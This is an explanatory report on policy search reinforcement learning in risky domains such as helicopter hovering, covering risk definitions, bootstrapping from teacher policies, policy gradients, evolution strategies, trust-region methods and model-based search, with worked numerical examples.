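# Policy search reinforcement learning and bootstrapping in risky domains

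## What do policy search, bootstrapping and risky domain mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by acting, receiving a numerical score after each step and adjusting its behaviour to increase the total. Policy search methods change the agent's rule of behaviour directly, whereas most other reinforcement learning methods first estimate how good each situation or action is and derive the behaviour from those estimates. Trial and error is harmless in a computer game but can destroy an aircraft, so researchers who work on risky tasks often give the agent a head start, such as recordings of a competent pilot or an autopilot that already works. This is usually called bootstrapping. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that policy search can be applied to risky domains,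 though usually with bootstrapping. The strength of that claim depends on what its terms cover and how many cases it was based on.

### A helicopter that must hover

Researchers have for years used the task of keeping a helicopter in one place as a test, and *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes it briefly. The state is the agent's full picture of the situation, here twelve numbers for the helicopter's position, orientation and how fast each is changing. An action is one setting of four controls: two tilt the thrust of the main rotor forwards or sideways, one governs its lift, and one governs the tail rotor, which turns the nose. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number. In this task the reward is negative and proportional to the distance from the target, so the best possible reward is zero. One flight is an episode, and it ends early if any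 of the twelve numbers passes a preset limit.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. It might be a neural network with twelve inputs and four outputs, in which case the network's weights are the policy's parameters and a policy search method adjusts those weights. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode,

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

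where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the weight of later rewards. Gusts of wind make R differ from flight to flight even under a fixed policy, so one compares policies by their expected return. The value function V^π(x) is the expected return of a flight that starts in state x and follows policy π. (García and Fernández use "return" for the expectation itself. Keeping the two apart is useful here, because a good average can include a few wrecks.)

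Exploration means trying actions other than the best one known so far. A common method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and the best known action otherwise. Another method adds a small random disturbance, called exploration noise, to the action the policy recommends. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) uses a version of the task in which a full flight lasts 6,000 steps, so even an ε of one per cent means about sixty random control settings per flight.

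### Error states and risk

A risky domain is a task in which some actions or states cause damage that cannot be undone. The damage need not be physical, since García and Fernández include company bankruptcies as well as helicopter crashes. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption fails in risky domains because the agent cannot recover from some states, such as a helicopter crash.

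Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, turned this into a definition. They mark out a set Φ of error states, undesirable or dangerous states in which the agent's control ends. The risk of policy π from state x is then the probability of ever reaching one:

ρ^π(x) = P(some xᵢ is in Φ | x₀ = x)

A flight that ends normally also ends in a terminal state, but that state is outside Φ, so it adds nothing to the risk. Geibel and Wysotzki fix a tolerated risk level ω and look for the policy with the highest value among those whose risk is at most ω. They don't simply minimize risk, because a helicopter could do that by never leaving the ground.

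If crashes carried a large negative reward, an optimal policy would tend to avoid them, as Geibel and Wysotzki grant, but nobody could tell from its return how often it crashes. The drone simulator *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), for example, has a hovering task that gives 0.5 for each step at the target, with deductions for drift, speed and tilt, and a deduction of 100 for a crash. Suppose (the following figures are invented) that policy A earns 50 on every flight and never crashes. Policy B holds its position better and earns 60, but on one flight in ten it crashes at the last moment and loses 100. Its expected return is 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 50, the same as A's. With a penalty of 1,000, the two would tie if B crashed on one flight in a hundred, and the return would still not show which policy was crashing.

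The penalty itself can also be odd. In the toy helicopter task of *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), the penalty is 1 point for melting the motor by overspeeding, and it can also be 1 point for landing far from the target. Geibel and Wysotzki make a more basic objection: when the return represents a chemical plant's yield, they think it inappropriate to include an explosion that may kill people in that return.

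Other researchers use "risk" to mean the variance of the return or its worst possible value. Both are poor measures of the risk of irreversible damage. A policy that wrecked the helicopter in exactly the same way one second into every flight would have a variance of zero but a risk of one. Geibel and Wysotzki found a less extreme case in a small grid world, where heading for the error states as fast as possible gave no higher variance than heading for the goal as fast as possible.

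Geibel and Wysotzki show that an agent can learn risk as it learns value, by summing a cost that is 1 when an episode hits an error state and 0 otherwise, provided that the discount factor for this sum is exactly 1. García and Fernández reprint the formula in their survey with a discount factor γ but omit this condition. At γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 would count as about 0.37 of a crash, and the sum would no longer be a probability.

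### Safety while learning and safety afterwards

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to keep performance reasonable or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Safety during learning and safety in deployment are separate demands, since an agent may wreck a hundred helicopters while learning a policy whose own risk is close to zero. An agent that only copies its autopilot may avoid wrecking any helicopters, but it may also learn nothing.

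The definition of risk covers both demands if applied to every policy the agent flies, including exploration noise. Over N training flights from the same starting state, the expected number of crashes is the sum of the N risks. At a risk of one in a thousand per flight, which sounds small for a finished policy, an agent that learns for 1,000 flights has about a 63 per cent chance of crashing at least once.

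According to García and Fernández, most methods that include risk in the objective aim only to produce a safe final policy, and how the agent explores matters little for that aim. This is reasonable in a simulator, where the agent can restart after a crash, but it doesn't help someone whose agent learns on the real machine.

García and Fernández point out in both works that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label it bad. If an agent starts with no knowledge and has never rolled the helicopter hard to the left, its estimate for that action is the programmer's default, the same as for every other untried action. Only the reward that follows the crash can change the estimate, and by then the helicopter is destroyed. Learning the risk function ρ does not remove the problem, since the agent must reach error states repeatedly before it can estimate ρ well. García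 and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments an agent cannot completely avoid undesirable situations without some outside knowledge.

The argument is strongest where the reward doesn't drop as failure approaches. In hovering, the reward does drop as the helicopter drifts from its target, so an agent could learn to avoid drifting well before it reaches the limit. But a reward based on distance doesn't reflect other dangers, such as when the helicopter is exactly on target but about to roll over.

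### Three meanings of bootstrapping

In policy search for risky domains, bootstrapping means supplying the agent with outside knowledge. García and Fernández describe it as a type of initialisation procedure in which the agent receives demonstrations, an existing policy or a rough value function before it acts for itself. This report uses the term slightly more broadly. García and Fernández separately classify methods that use demonstrations to fit a model of the system and derive a policy from it offline. Here, such methods count as bootstrapping whenever further learning starts from the resulting policy.

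Textbooks on reinforcement learning use the same word for updating one value estimate from another. After a step from state x to state x′ with reward r, the agent might apply

V(x) ← V(x) + α[r + γV(x′) − V(x)]

where α is a step size. The target r + γV(x′) contains V(x′), which is itself a guess, so the estimates pull themselves up by one another. The alternative is to wait for the episode to end and use the return that actually came in. An algorithm can easily bootstrap in one sense and not in the other: PI-SRL, the method that García and Fernández propose in their article on safe exploration, starts from a teacher's behaviour and yet computes its values by averaging the returns of whole episodes.

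In statistics, bootstrapping has a different meaning, which is estimating uncertainty by resampling data. Given the returns of fifty test flights, a statistician draws fifty of them at random with replacement, takes the mean, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the means indicates how far to trust the original average. This is a useful check on performance but a bad one on rare disasters, because if none of the fifty flights crashed, no resample will contain a crash either.

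### What the 2015 survey claimed

García and Fernández sorted safe reinforcement learning methods by what they change. One branch changes the objective, so that the agent maximises its worst-case return, a mixture of return and risk, or its return subject to a constraint. The other branch keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores, using either a running measure of risk to steer its choices or external knowledge. That knowledge may be initial knowledge, a set of demonstrations or a teacher's advice during learning. Bootstrapping belongs to this second branch, under initial knowledge.

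In their discussion of which learning algorithms the field uses, García and Fernández define policy search methods as methods that directly modify a policy over time to increase the expected long-term reward, using search or other optimisation techniques. They then name policy search and relational reinforcement learning (which describes states and actions in a logical language) among the "techniques that can be applied to risky domains", and add that these "usually refer to the use of bootstrapping approaches".

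That sentence means only that people had done this, and it includes no crash rate or comparison with other families of methods. The evidence for "usually" is also thin, because it comes from two cases on one task. García and Fernández classify thirty entries in a table that covers most of the methods they survey: twenty-one model-free (learning from experienced rewards without a model of the environment), six model-based, one relational and two policy search. Both policy search entries evolve neural networks to hover a simulated helicopter, and both begin from a teacher's policy.

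The count of two policy search methods depends on how García and Fernández label them. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, 2012) develops policy gradient algorithms, which shift a policy's parameters along the estimated slope of an objective. These algorithms modify a policy directly by optimisation, though the objective includes the variance as well as the expected cost. García and Fernández label the method model-free and group it with methods that change the objective, rather than those that use prior knowledge. If it were labelled policy search, there would be three such methods, one of which does not use a teacher.

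Their reference list also leaves out *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, in which Ng, Kim and colleagues fitted a model of the helicopter's dynamics and used it to learn to hover. Learning in a model avoids making the early mistakes in real flight and doesn't require a finished policy to start from, but somebody still has to fly the helicopter first to collect the data.

García and Fernández call policy search good at avoiding risky situations, but they attribute the safe exploration in both helicopter methods to the teachers in the initial population. They add that extracting knowledge from a network's weights is so hard that building in further protection during learning becomes almost impossible. They report no comparison with the same search started from random weights, so their survey is better evidence for the safety of starting from teachers than for the safety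 of policy search itself.

### Three jobs for a prior policy

A policy that exists before learning begins can serve three purposes. One is as a starting policy, from which the search begins. *Hovering Flight of Soft-Actuated Insect-Scale Micro Aerial Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a policy to imitate a controller that could already hover, then improved it with PPO, a widely used policy search algorithm. The influence of a starting policy fades as the search moves away from it. García and Fernández warn that exploration after such a start can lead the agent to new states where it has no information on how to act.

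A fallback policy stays unchanged and takes over when the agent is in danger or in an unfamiliar state. The same policy can also provide the initial demonstrations. In PI-SRL, for example, one teacher supplies both the demonstrations and the actions for unknown states. García and Fernández call this teacher the "baseline behavior" and assume that its performance is far from optimal. It only needs to be safer than acting at random.

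The baseline policy, in the sense used here, is a standard for comparison and need not fly at all while the agent learns. Its expected return sets a minimum, α, and a new policy is acceptable only if its own expected return is at least α. García and Fernández recommend this constraint where a reasonably good policy already exists and the aim is to improve on it without falling below a safety margin. They also object that the constraint does not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. For example, if policy A above is the baseline and α is set at 50, policy B is acceptable even though it crashes on one flight in ten.

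## How does policy search raise expected long-term reward?

Policy search treats learning as an optimisation problem over the policy's parameters. Collect the parameters in a vector θ, write π_θ for the policy they produce, and define the objective

J(θ) = E[R]

where R is the return of one episode. The average runs over everything random in the episode: the starting state, the gusts of wind and the policy's own choice of actions. The aim is to find the θ with the highest J. García and Fernández call this the risk-neutral criterion, because it ignores how widely returns spread around their average.

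A simple helicopter policy might compute each of its four controls as a weighted sum of the twelve state numbers. It would have 48 parameters, so J would be a function over a 48-dimensional space. The agent can only estimate J one point at a time, by flying with a particular θ and recording the return, which is a noisy measurement of J(θ).

### Changing the policy or changing the values

Value-based methods estimate Q(x, a), the expected return after taking action a in state x and following the policy from then on. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate, so the policy changes only when a different action gets the highest estimate. If two actions have almost equal estimates, a tiny correction can switch the agent from one to the other. With continuous controls, the agent also has to search for the best action at every step.

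In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2013) give a reason to search for a policy without estimating a value function. In large problems, the value function can be complicated and hard to approximate even when a simple policy performs very well. Their example is a policy for riding a simulated bicycle. It computes the torque on the handlebars and the lean of the rider from fifteen features of the state, so it has only thirty weights.

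The two approaches overlap in practice. Many policy search algorithms also learn a value function, but they use it to evaluate the actions the agent has tried, and the policy still has its own parameters.

### The policy gradient

The gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in parameter space in which J rises fastest. If the agent could compute it, it could increase J by taking small steps in that direction, θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where α is the step size. But estimating the gradient from flights alone is difficult.

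Let τ stand for a trajectory, the complete sequence of states and actions in one episode, and let p_θ(τ) be its probability under the policy π_θ. Then

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) R(τ), so ∇J(θ) = Σ ∇p_θ(τ) R(τ)

with both sums over all trajectories. The second sum is not an average over flights, because ∇p_θ(τ) is not a probability. But the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, so ∇p_θ(τ) = p_θ(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ), and therefore

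∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ)]

This is an average over flights under the current policy. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probability of the starting state, the probabilities of the chosen actions, and the probabilities that the physics produces each next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the action terms contain θ. The rest have zero gradient, which leaves

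∇J(θ) = E[R Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | xₜ)]

So the agent needs no model of the helicopter. After each flight, it computes which change in θ would have made its actions more likely and multiplies that change by the return. The average of these products over many flights gives the gradient. This formula is called the likelihood-ratio estimator.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, derived updates of this kind for neural networks whose units choose their outputs at random, and called them REINFORCE algorithms. For a task with one decision and a reward r, each parameter changes by

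Δθ = α(r − b) ∂log π_θ(a | x)/∂θ

where b is a baseline that must not depend on the chosen action. Williams proved that the average update never points downhill, and that with a single constant step size it equals α times the true gradient. He did not prove that the algorithm finds the best policy. In one simple two-action case the expected movement is always towards the better action, and yet the agent has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one.

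The baseline b doesn't change the average gradient estimate, because action probabilities always sum to one, which makes the average of ∇log π_θ zero. But it can greatly change how much the estimates vary. If every flight returns between −1,000 and −900 and b is zero, every flight makes the actions it took less likely, and worse flights do so more strongly. With b = −950, only flights that return less than −950 have this effect, and flights that return more make their actions more likely.

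A long flight brings a further source of scatter. The formula credits or blames every action for the whole return, including rewards that came before it, and Williams reported that the version for whole episodes was especially slow for this reason. Later algorithms replace the return with an estimate of the advantage,

A(x, a) = Q(x, a) − V(x)

which measures how much better action a is than the policy's average behaviour in state x. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the most common form as the average of Â ∇log π_θ(a | x) over time steps, where Â is the estimated advantage.

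The simplest estimate uses a learned value function and one step of experience:

Â = rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)

The one-step error depends on one gust of wind rather than every later gust in the flight, so it varies much less. But it uses one value estimate to correct another, which is bootstrapping in the textbook sense, and if the value function V is wrong, the gradient is biased. Generalised advantage estimation blends one-step errors from successive steps, with a parameter λ that sets how much later steps count. In a risky domain, the bias matters most near the error states, where a careful agent has little experience from which to learn V.

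### An agent that crashes above 2

In this invented example, an agent chooses the speed a of a motor once per trial. The reward equals a if a is at most 2. Above 2, the motor breaks and the reward is −10. The policy draws a from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 0.5, and the agent learns only θ.

Let z = (2 − θ)/0.5, the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations. Write φ for the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ for the probability of a draw below a given value. The crash probability is then 1 − Φ(z), and

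J(θ) = θΦ(z) − 0.5φ(z) − 10(1 − Φ(z))

∇J(θ) = Φ(z) − 24φ(z)

The first term of the gradient is the gain from running slightly faster on the trials that stay below the threshold. The second is the loss from pushing more trials over it. Each trial that crosses it lowers the reward by 12, from 2 to −10, and dividing 12 by the standard deviation of 0.5 gives 24.

| θ | Expected reward | Gradient | Crash rate |
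|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.003% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.13% |
| 0.93 | 0.73 | about 0 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.72 | −0.32 | 2.3% |
| 2 | −4.20 | −9.07 | 50% |
| 3 | −9.73 | −1.27 | 98% |

The search ends near θ = 0.93. The agent has solved its problem exactly as posed, yet it still breaks the motor on about one trial in sixty. Changing the penalty from −10 to −1,000 lowers the best θ to about 0.17 and the rate to about one trial in 7,800. No finite penalty brings the rate to zero while the noise stays on, because normally distributed noise has no upper limit.

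In this example, the risk comes entirely from exploration noise. An agent that stopped exploring and always chose 0.93 would never crash. A real helicopter also faces gusts, so some of its risk would remain without the noise. The best θ also depends on the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the best θ rises to about 1.39, where the crash rate is about 0.75%.

Williams showed that an agent can learn the standard deviation along with the mean. His rule reduces the standard deviation when an action far from the mean gets a bad result. In this example, such actions cause most crashes once θ is below 1. But in his simulations, when rewards were never negative and there was no baseline, the standard deviation could shrink to zero before the mean reached a local maximum of reward.

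For this policy, ∇log π_θ is (a − θ)/0.25. At θ = 1, without a baseline, a trial with a = 1.4 contributes 1.4 × 1.6 = 2.24 to the gradient estimate, and a crash at a = 2.1 contributes −10 × 4.4 = −44. If the agent averages twenty trials per update, about 63% of batches contain no crash. In those batches the estimate averages +0.78, although the true gradient is −0.32. So in most batches the agent tends to move closer to the threshold, and only the rare crashes, with their very large contributions, move it back.

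### Varying whole policies

Another way to increase J is to change the parameters themselves and measure how the return changes. The simplest such method is finite differences. For each parameter, the helicopter flies once with the parameter raised by a small amount h and once with it lowered by h, and the difference in returns is divided by 2h. The 48-parameter helicopter policy would need 96 flights for one gradient, and several times that number in practice because each return is noisy.

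Evolution strategies change all the parameters at once. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, tested, each of n trial policies gets its own random vector uᵢ from a standard normal distribution. The agent flies a full episode with parameters θ + σuᵢ, records the return Fᵢ, and after all n episodes updates

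θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) Σ Fᵢuᵢ

The update moves θ in the direction of perturbations that led to high returns. The method treats the episode as a black box, so it needs neither a value function nor the derivative of the policy. Salimans and colleagues point out that the method amounts to finite differences in randomly chosen directions.

In the motor example, with the same noise of 0.5, evolution strategies give the same estimate as REINFORCE without a baseline, because adding noise to the mean is the same as adding it to the action. In a helicopter flight of 6,000 steps, however, a policy gradient method draws fresh noise for every action, while evolution strategies draw one perturbation and keep it for the whole flight. Salimans and colleagues argue that, with simple estimators, the scatter of the policy gradient estimate therefore grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps, while the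 corresponding part of the scatter for evolution strategies does not depend on the number of steps. This favours evolution strategies when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and no good value estimates are available.

"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" describes a method that matched A3C, a policy gradient algorithm of the time, on most Atari games but used three to ten times as much experience. It was still fast because separate computers could run the episodes and needed to exchange only single numbers. With 1,440 parallel workers, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under ten minutes. This speed depends on running many episodes at once, which is possible with a thousand simulators but not with one helicopter.

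To reduce scatter, Salimans and colleagues try each perturbation u together with its opposite −u. For small perturbations, an improvement in one direction means a loss in the other, so the agent regularly flies policies worse than the one it already has. The researchers also replace the returns with their ranks before computing the update, so that outliers do not dominate it. In a risky domain, the outliers are often crashes. Once a crash ranks last in its batch, a penalty of 100,000 has the same effect as a penalty of 100, so designers can no longer discourage crashes in the usual way, by making the penalty larger.

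Neuroevolution applies a looser form of the same idea to neural networks. The agent keeps a population of networks, tests each one in flight, keeps those with the highest returns, and produces the next generation by recombining and randomly altering them. It doesn't need to estimate a gradient. The two helicopter methods that García and Fernández listed as policy search belong to this family. More elaborate methods also learn which perturbations tend to raise the return. CMA-ES, the best-known evolution strategy, does this by fitting a normal distribution with a full covariance matrix to the population, and it has done very well on problems with a low or medium number of parameters.

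Under any selection rule, the agent must try a policy before it can reject it. Salimans and colleagues trained simulated humanoids that learned to walk sideways and backwards, gaits that never appeared with TRPO, a policy gradient algorithm described below. Such variety is welcome in a simulator but riskier on a physical machine, which can fall over.

### Limiting each update

A gradient gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters, but not how far to change them. In the motor example, the gradient at θ = 0 is almost exactly 1. With a step size of 3, one update would take the agent from a policy that almost never crashes to one that crashes on 98% of trials, and the data from θ = 0 would probably contain no sign of this danger. Several algorithms therefore limit how much the policy can change in one update.

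They measure the change with the KL divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

which is zero when they are identical and grows as they separate. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, and means that differ by Δ, it equals Δ²/2σ². If σ is 0.5, moving the mean by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.02. If σ is 0.05, the same move gives 2. A limit on the divergence therefore allows smaller steps when the policy is nearly deterministic, whereas a limit on the change in θ would treat the two cases alike.

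Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, built an algorithm, REPS, directly on such a limit. Let q(x, a) be the share of each state and action in the observed data, and p(x, a) the share that a new policy would produce. REPS looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those for which KL(p‖q) ≤ δ. When the data come from the previous policy, the solution is

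π_new(a | x) ∝ π_old(a | x) exp(B(x, a)/η)

Here B(x, a) is the reward plus the expected value of the next state minus the value of the present one, and ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The optimisation determines η, and a tighter limit makes it larger. Suppose two actions start out equally likely and their values of B differ by 1. The probability of the better action rises to 73% with η = 1, but only to 55% with η = 5.

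Because the update multiplies old probabilities, an action with probability zero stays at zero. If the agent stores the probabilities in a table and the starting policy never rolls the helicopter hard to the left in some state, REPS will never introduce that action there. Most policies for continuous control give every action some small probability, so this protects them only partially. Peters and colleagues warn that too large a limit can destroy the policy.

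Trust region policy optimisation, or TRPO, applies the idea to large neural networks. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, collect flights with the old policy and use them to judge candidates for the new one. They weight each recorded action by the ratio

w(θ) = π_θ(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

and solve

maximise E[w(θ) A(x, a)] subject to E[KL(π_old(· | x)‖π_θ(· | x))] ≤ δ

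An action that the new policy would take twice as often as the old one counts double. But the averages are still taken over the states that the old policy visited, so the calculation ignores any change in where the helicopter goes. This makes no difference for very small steps, but the error grows as steps get larger, which is why they are limited to a trust region.

The theory behind TRPO provides a lower bound on the improvement, but using the penalty in that bound would make the steps very small in practice. Schulman and colleagues therefore use the simpler limit above, which applies to the average divergence over visited states. They would have preferred to limit the divergence in every state, but that involves too many constraints to solve. Limiting only the average is a weakness in risky domains, because a competent policy rarely visits states close to a crash. Those states therefore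 have little weight in the average, and the new policy may behave very differently in them without exceeding the limit.

Solving the constrained problem takes some machinery. TRPO approximates the objective by a linear function and the constraint by a quadratic one, and then computes a step with an iterative method. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, the algorithm that fine-tuned the hovering insect-scale robot, replaces all this with a change to the objective:

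maximise E[min(w(θ)Â, clip(w(θ), 1 − c, 1 + c)Â)]

The function clip returns w(θ) if it lies between 1 − c and 1 + c, and otherwise the nearer end of that range. With c = 0.2, raising the probability of an action that turned out better than expected improves the objective only until w reaches 1.2. For an action that turned out worse, lowering its probability stops helping once w falls to 0.8. The minimum keeps the clipping from applying when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. If a bad action has become 50% more likely, for example, the objective uses the unclipped value, so making the action less likely still improves it.

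Clipping removes the incentive to move w too far, but updates driven by other actions can still push it outside the range. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as approximating a trust region without TRPO's second-order computation. Clipping's simplicity helped PPO become one of the most popular algorithms for learning from the current policy's own experience, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024).

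Schulman and colleagues measured how much the limit matters in their PPO experiments, using seven simulated robotics tasks with three runs each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at c = 0.2, and 0.74 with the best KL penalty variant instead of clipping. With neither, the average was −0.39, because on the half-cheetah running task, training left the policy far worse than the random one it began with. This is good evidence that unlimited updates can ruin a policy, but it is weak evidence about crashes because the scores measure returns.

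Limiting how much a policy can change in one update also limits improvements. After a crash, PPO's objective rewards reducing the probability of the fatal action by only about a fifth in that update, and PPO must collect new data before reducing it further. The limit also doesn't distinguish between changes that reduce risk and changes that increase it. In the motor example, a KL limit of 0.02 lets the agent move from 0.93 to 1.03 in one update, which raises the crash rate from 1.6% to 2.6%. If an agent must keep risk below a tolerated level, the problem needs a separate constraint on that risk. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) extends trust region updates to problems with such constraints.

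### Searching inside a model

All the methods so far can run on the real machine or in a simulator. Model-based policy search first obtains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, then uses it to improve the policy in simulation before running it on the real machine.

PEGASUS, Ng and Jordan's method, makes the search easier by fixing the simulator's random numbers in advance. A simulator normally draws new numbers on every run, so one policy can look better than another just because it met lighter winds. Ng and Jordan draw m scenarios once, each consisting of a starting state and all the random numbers the simulator will use. They run every candidate policy on these same scenarios and average each policy's returns. The estimate of J is then a deterministic function of θ, which any standard optimiser can maximise.

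They also tested the search on a simulated bicycle, which had to reach a goal one kilometre away and fell over if it tilted by more than 12 degrees. The search used thirty scenarios of 500 steps each. Over ten repetitions, the median distance ridden was between 0.995 and 1.07 kilometres, and the worst of 500 test rides was also about 1.07 kilometres. A ride could be slightly shorter than one kilometre because the goal had a radius of ten metres. In the earlier study that introduced the simulator, the policies wandered and rode about seven kilometres, with a best ride of 1.7 kilometres.

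When disasters are rare, fixed scenarios can make a policy look safer than it is. In the motor example, suppose the search draws thirty noise values once and settles on the highest θ at which none of them causes a crash. The next real trial crashes only if its noise exceeds all thirty. The largest of thirty-one independent draws is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance of a crash is one in 31, or 3.2%. That is twice the crash rate at the true optimum, even though the policy never crashed in simulation. Ng and Jordan prove that, for a limited class of policies, a moderate number of scenarios makes all the estimates accurate to within a chosen error, but a small error in return can still hide a crash rate that matters.

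PEGASUS needs an existing model, which in the helicopter work of Ng, Kim and colleagues came from recorded flights. PILCO, an algorithm by Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen, learns its model while improving the policy. It first records trials with random controls and fits a Gaussian process to them, a statistical model that gives each prediction together with its uncertainty. To evaluate a policy, it predicts a distribution of states step by step, so uncertainty about the model widens the predicted range of outcomes. It computes the gradient of the expected long-term cost through these predictions, improves the policy, runs it once on the real system, adds the new data to the model and repeats.

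Accounting for the model's uncertainty guards against a common failure, in which the search finds a policy that works only because the model is wrong. García and Fernández observe the same problem with simulators. Heavily optimised policies tend to rely on the simulator's simplifications, and the learned parameters often don't work on the real robot. Accounting for uncertainty lets PILCO learn from few real trials, but the first ones are random, and a random trial on a helicopter is likely to end in a crash.

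### Where the search starts

Each of these methods needs a starting θ, and in the motor example that choice affects how many motors break during learning. About 98% of trials crash at θ = 3, compared with about 3 in 100,000 at θ = 0. Suppose the agent runs twenty trials per update and each update moves θ by 0.1 in the right direction, the largest step that a KL limit of 0.02 allows. Starting from 3, it breaks about 210 motors in the 420 trials it takes to get near the optimum, whereas starting from 0 it breaks an average of fewer than one motor over 200 trials.

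Both searches end near θ = 0.93, with the same crash rate of 1.6%. The good start prevented almost all the damage during learning but did not affect the safety of the final policy. If the agent had started at θ = 4, it might never have reached that policy. Nearly every trial there ends in a crash with the same reward of −10, and the gradient is only about −0.003, so ordinary gradient steps would barely change θ.

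Too much exploration can also easily spoil a good start. Doubling the standard deviation to 1 while leaving θ at 0 raises the crash rate from 0.003% to 2.3%, about 700 times as high. García and Fernández point out that any exploration with a normally distributed random component carries some chance of reaching dangerous states. That chance depends on the width of the noise compared with the distance to the danger, and that distance is usually unknown when an agent is new to the task.

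In the motor example, expected reward has a single peak, so every search that changes the policy ends at the same place. Harder problems have many peaks, and the result can also depend on the initial policy. Peters and colleagues used REPS to choose among prepared strokes for a simulated robot playing table tennis, with a reward of 1 for each successful hit. The search could settle prematurely at a success rate of about 39% when the initial policy succeeded on about 24% of balls, but it reached up to 59% from a better initial policy.

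## Why is policy search said to suit risky domains?

Most of the arguments come from robotics. *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (Kober, Bagnell and Peters, 2013) explains why robot projects often use policy search, although much early machine learning research concentrated on value functions. *A Survey on Policy Search for Robotics* (Deisenroth, Neumann and Peters, 2013) calls it well suited to robotics. But a method can suit robots without suiting risky domains. Robotics researchers want methods that can handle many joints and learn from few trials, and a failure may waste only a few seconds, as when a robot arm misses a table tennis ball. In a risky domain, a method needs to make error states less likely, and only some of the arguments are about that.

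### Gradual change

One argument is that policy search makes dangerous changes in behaviour less likely. Kober and colleagues describe how a value-based agent's sudden switches between actions can lead to further switches. The values depend on the policy, so a small change in the policy may cause a large change in the values, which then causes a large change in the policy. They acknowledge that this may lead to a good solution faster. But when the agent has to approximate its value function, as it must for a helicopter, learning often becomes unstable, and on a real machine too large a change may lead to a dangerous decision. Policy search methods usually consider only the current policy and its neighbourhood, and improve the policy gradually.

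Switching between two actions of nearly equal value does no harm if the estimates are right, but choosing the action with the highest estimate favours actions the agent overrates. Suppose a thousand control settings are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The setting with the highest estimate is then overestimated by about 3.2 on average. An untried setting that would roll a helicopter over can get the highest estimate through one such error. A policy gradient method learns from actions the agent has taken and shifts their probabilities a little at a time, so one bad estimate usually does less damage.

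However, policy search is gradual only if something keeps its updates small. When Schulman and colleagues removed the limit on PPO's updates, the policy trained to control a simulated runner performed far worse than a random one. A designer can also make a value-based agent change gradually, for example by having it follow its previous policy on nine out of ten time steps. The argument therefore supports limiting change more than it supports policy search.

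Small steps also mean more flights, each of which could end in a crash, so learning speed also affects safety. Kober and colleagues say natural policy gradients, including those of Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal, converge faster than early gradient methods such as REINFORCE. Natural gradient methods measure the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities rather than the parameters.

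### Small changes in weights, large changes in flight

Gradual changes to a policy's weights can change its actions abruptly. In a hypothetical network of sixteen layers with one unit each, where every unit multiplies its input by a weight of 1, raising every weight by 5% multiplies the output by 1.05¹⁶, or about 2.2. With a single layer, the same change raises the output by only 5%.

In *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in neuroevolution, which alters networks at random and keeps the better ones. They argue that randomly changing thousands or millions of weights will probably break what a large network can already do. Some weights are also far more sensitive than others, because a change near the inputs affects every later layer. Mutations small enough to be safe for the most sensitive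 weights may hardly change the rest, which makes the search very slow.

Their remedy is to control how much the outputs change. During the parent network's test run, the program stores a sample of the inputs, x₁ to x_I, together with the network's outputs. The divergence that a mutation δ causes is then

D(δ) = (1/I) Σᵢ Σₖ (yₖ(xᵢ; w) − yₖ(xᵢ; w + δ))²

where w is the vector of weights and yₖ is the network's k-th output. The simplest method, safe mutation through rescaling, picks a random direction for δ and adjusts its length until D reaches a chosen target. Safe mutation through gradients works weight by weight. It calculates how strongly the outputs respond to each weight and divides that weight's random change by the result, so a weight ten times as sensitive as another changes a tenth as much.

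Both methods work from the stored inputs, so they don't need another run of the task. This could be valuable in a risky domain, where a program could reject a drastic mutation before testing it in flight.

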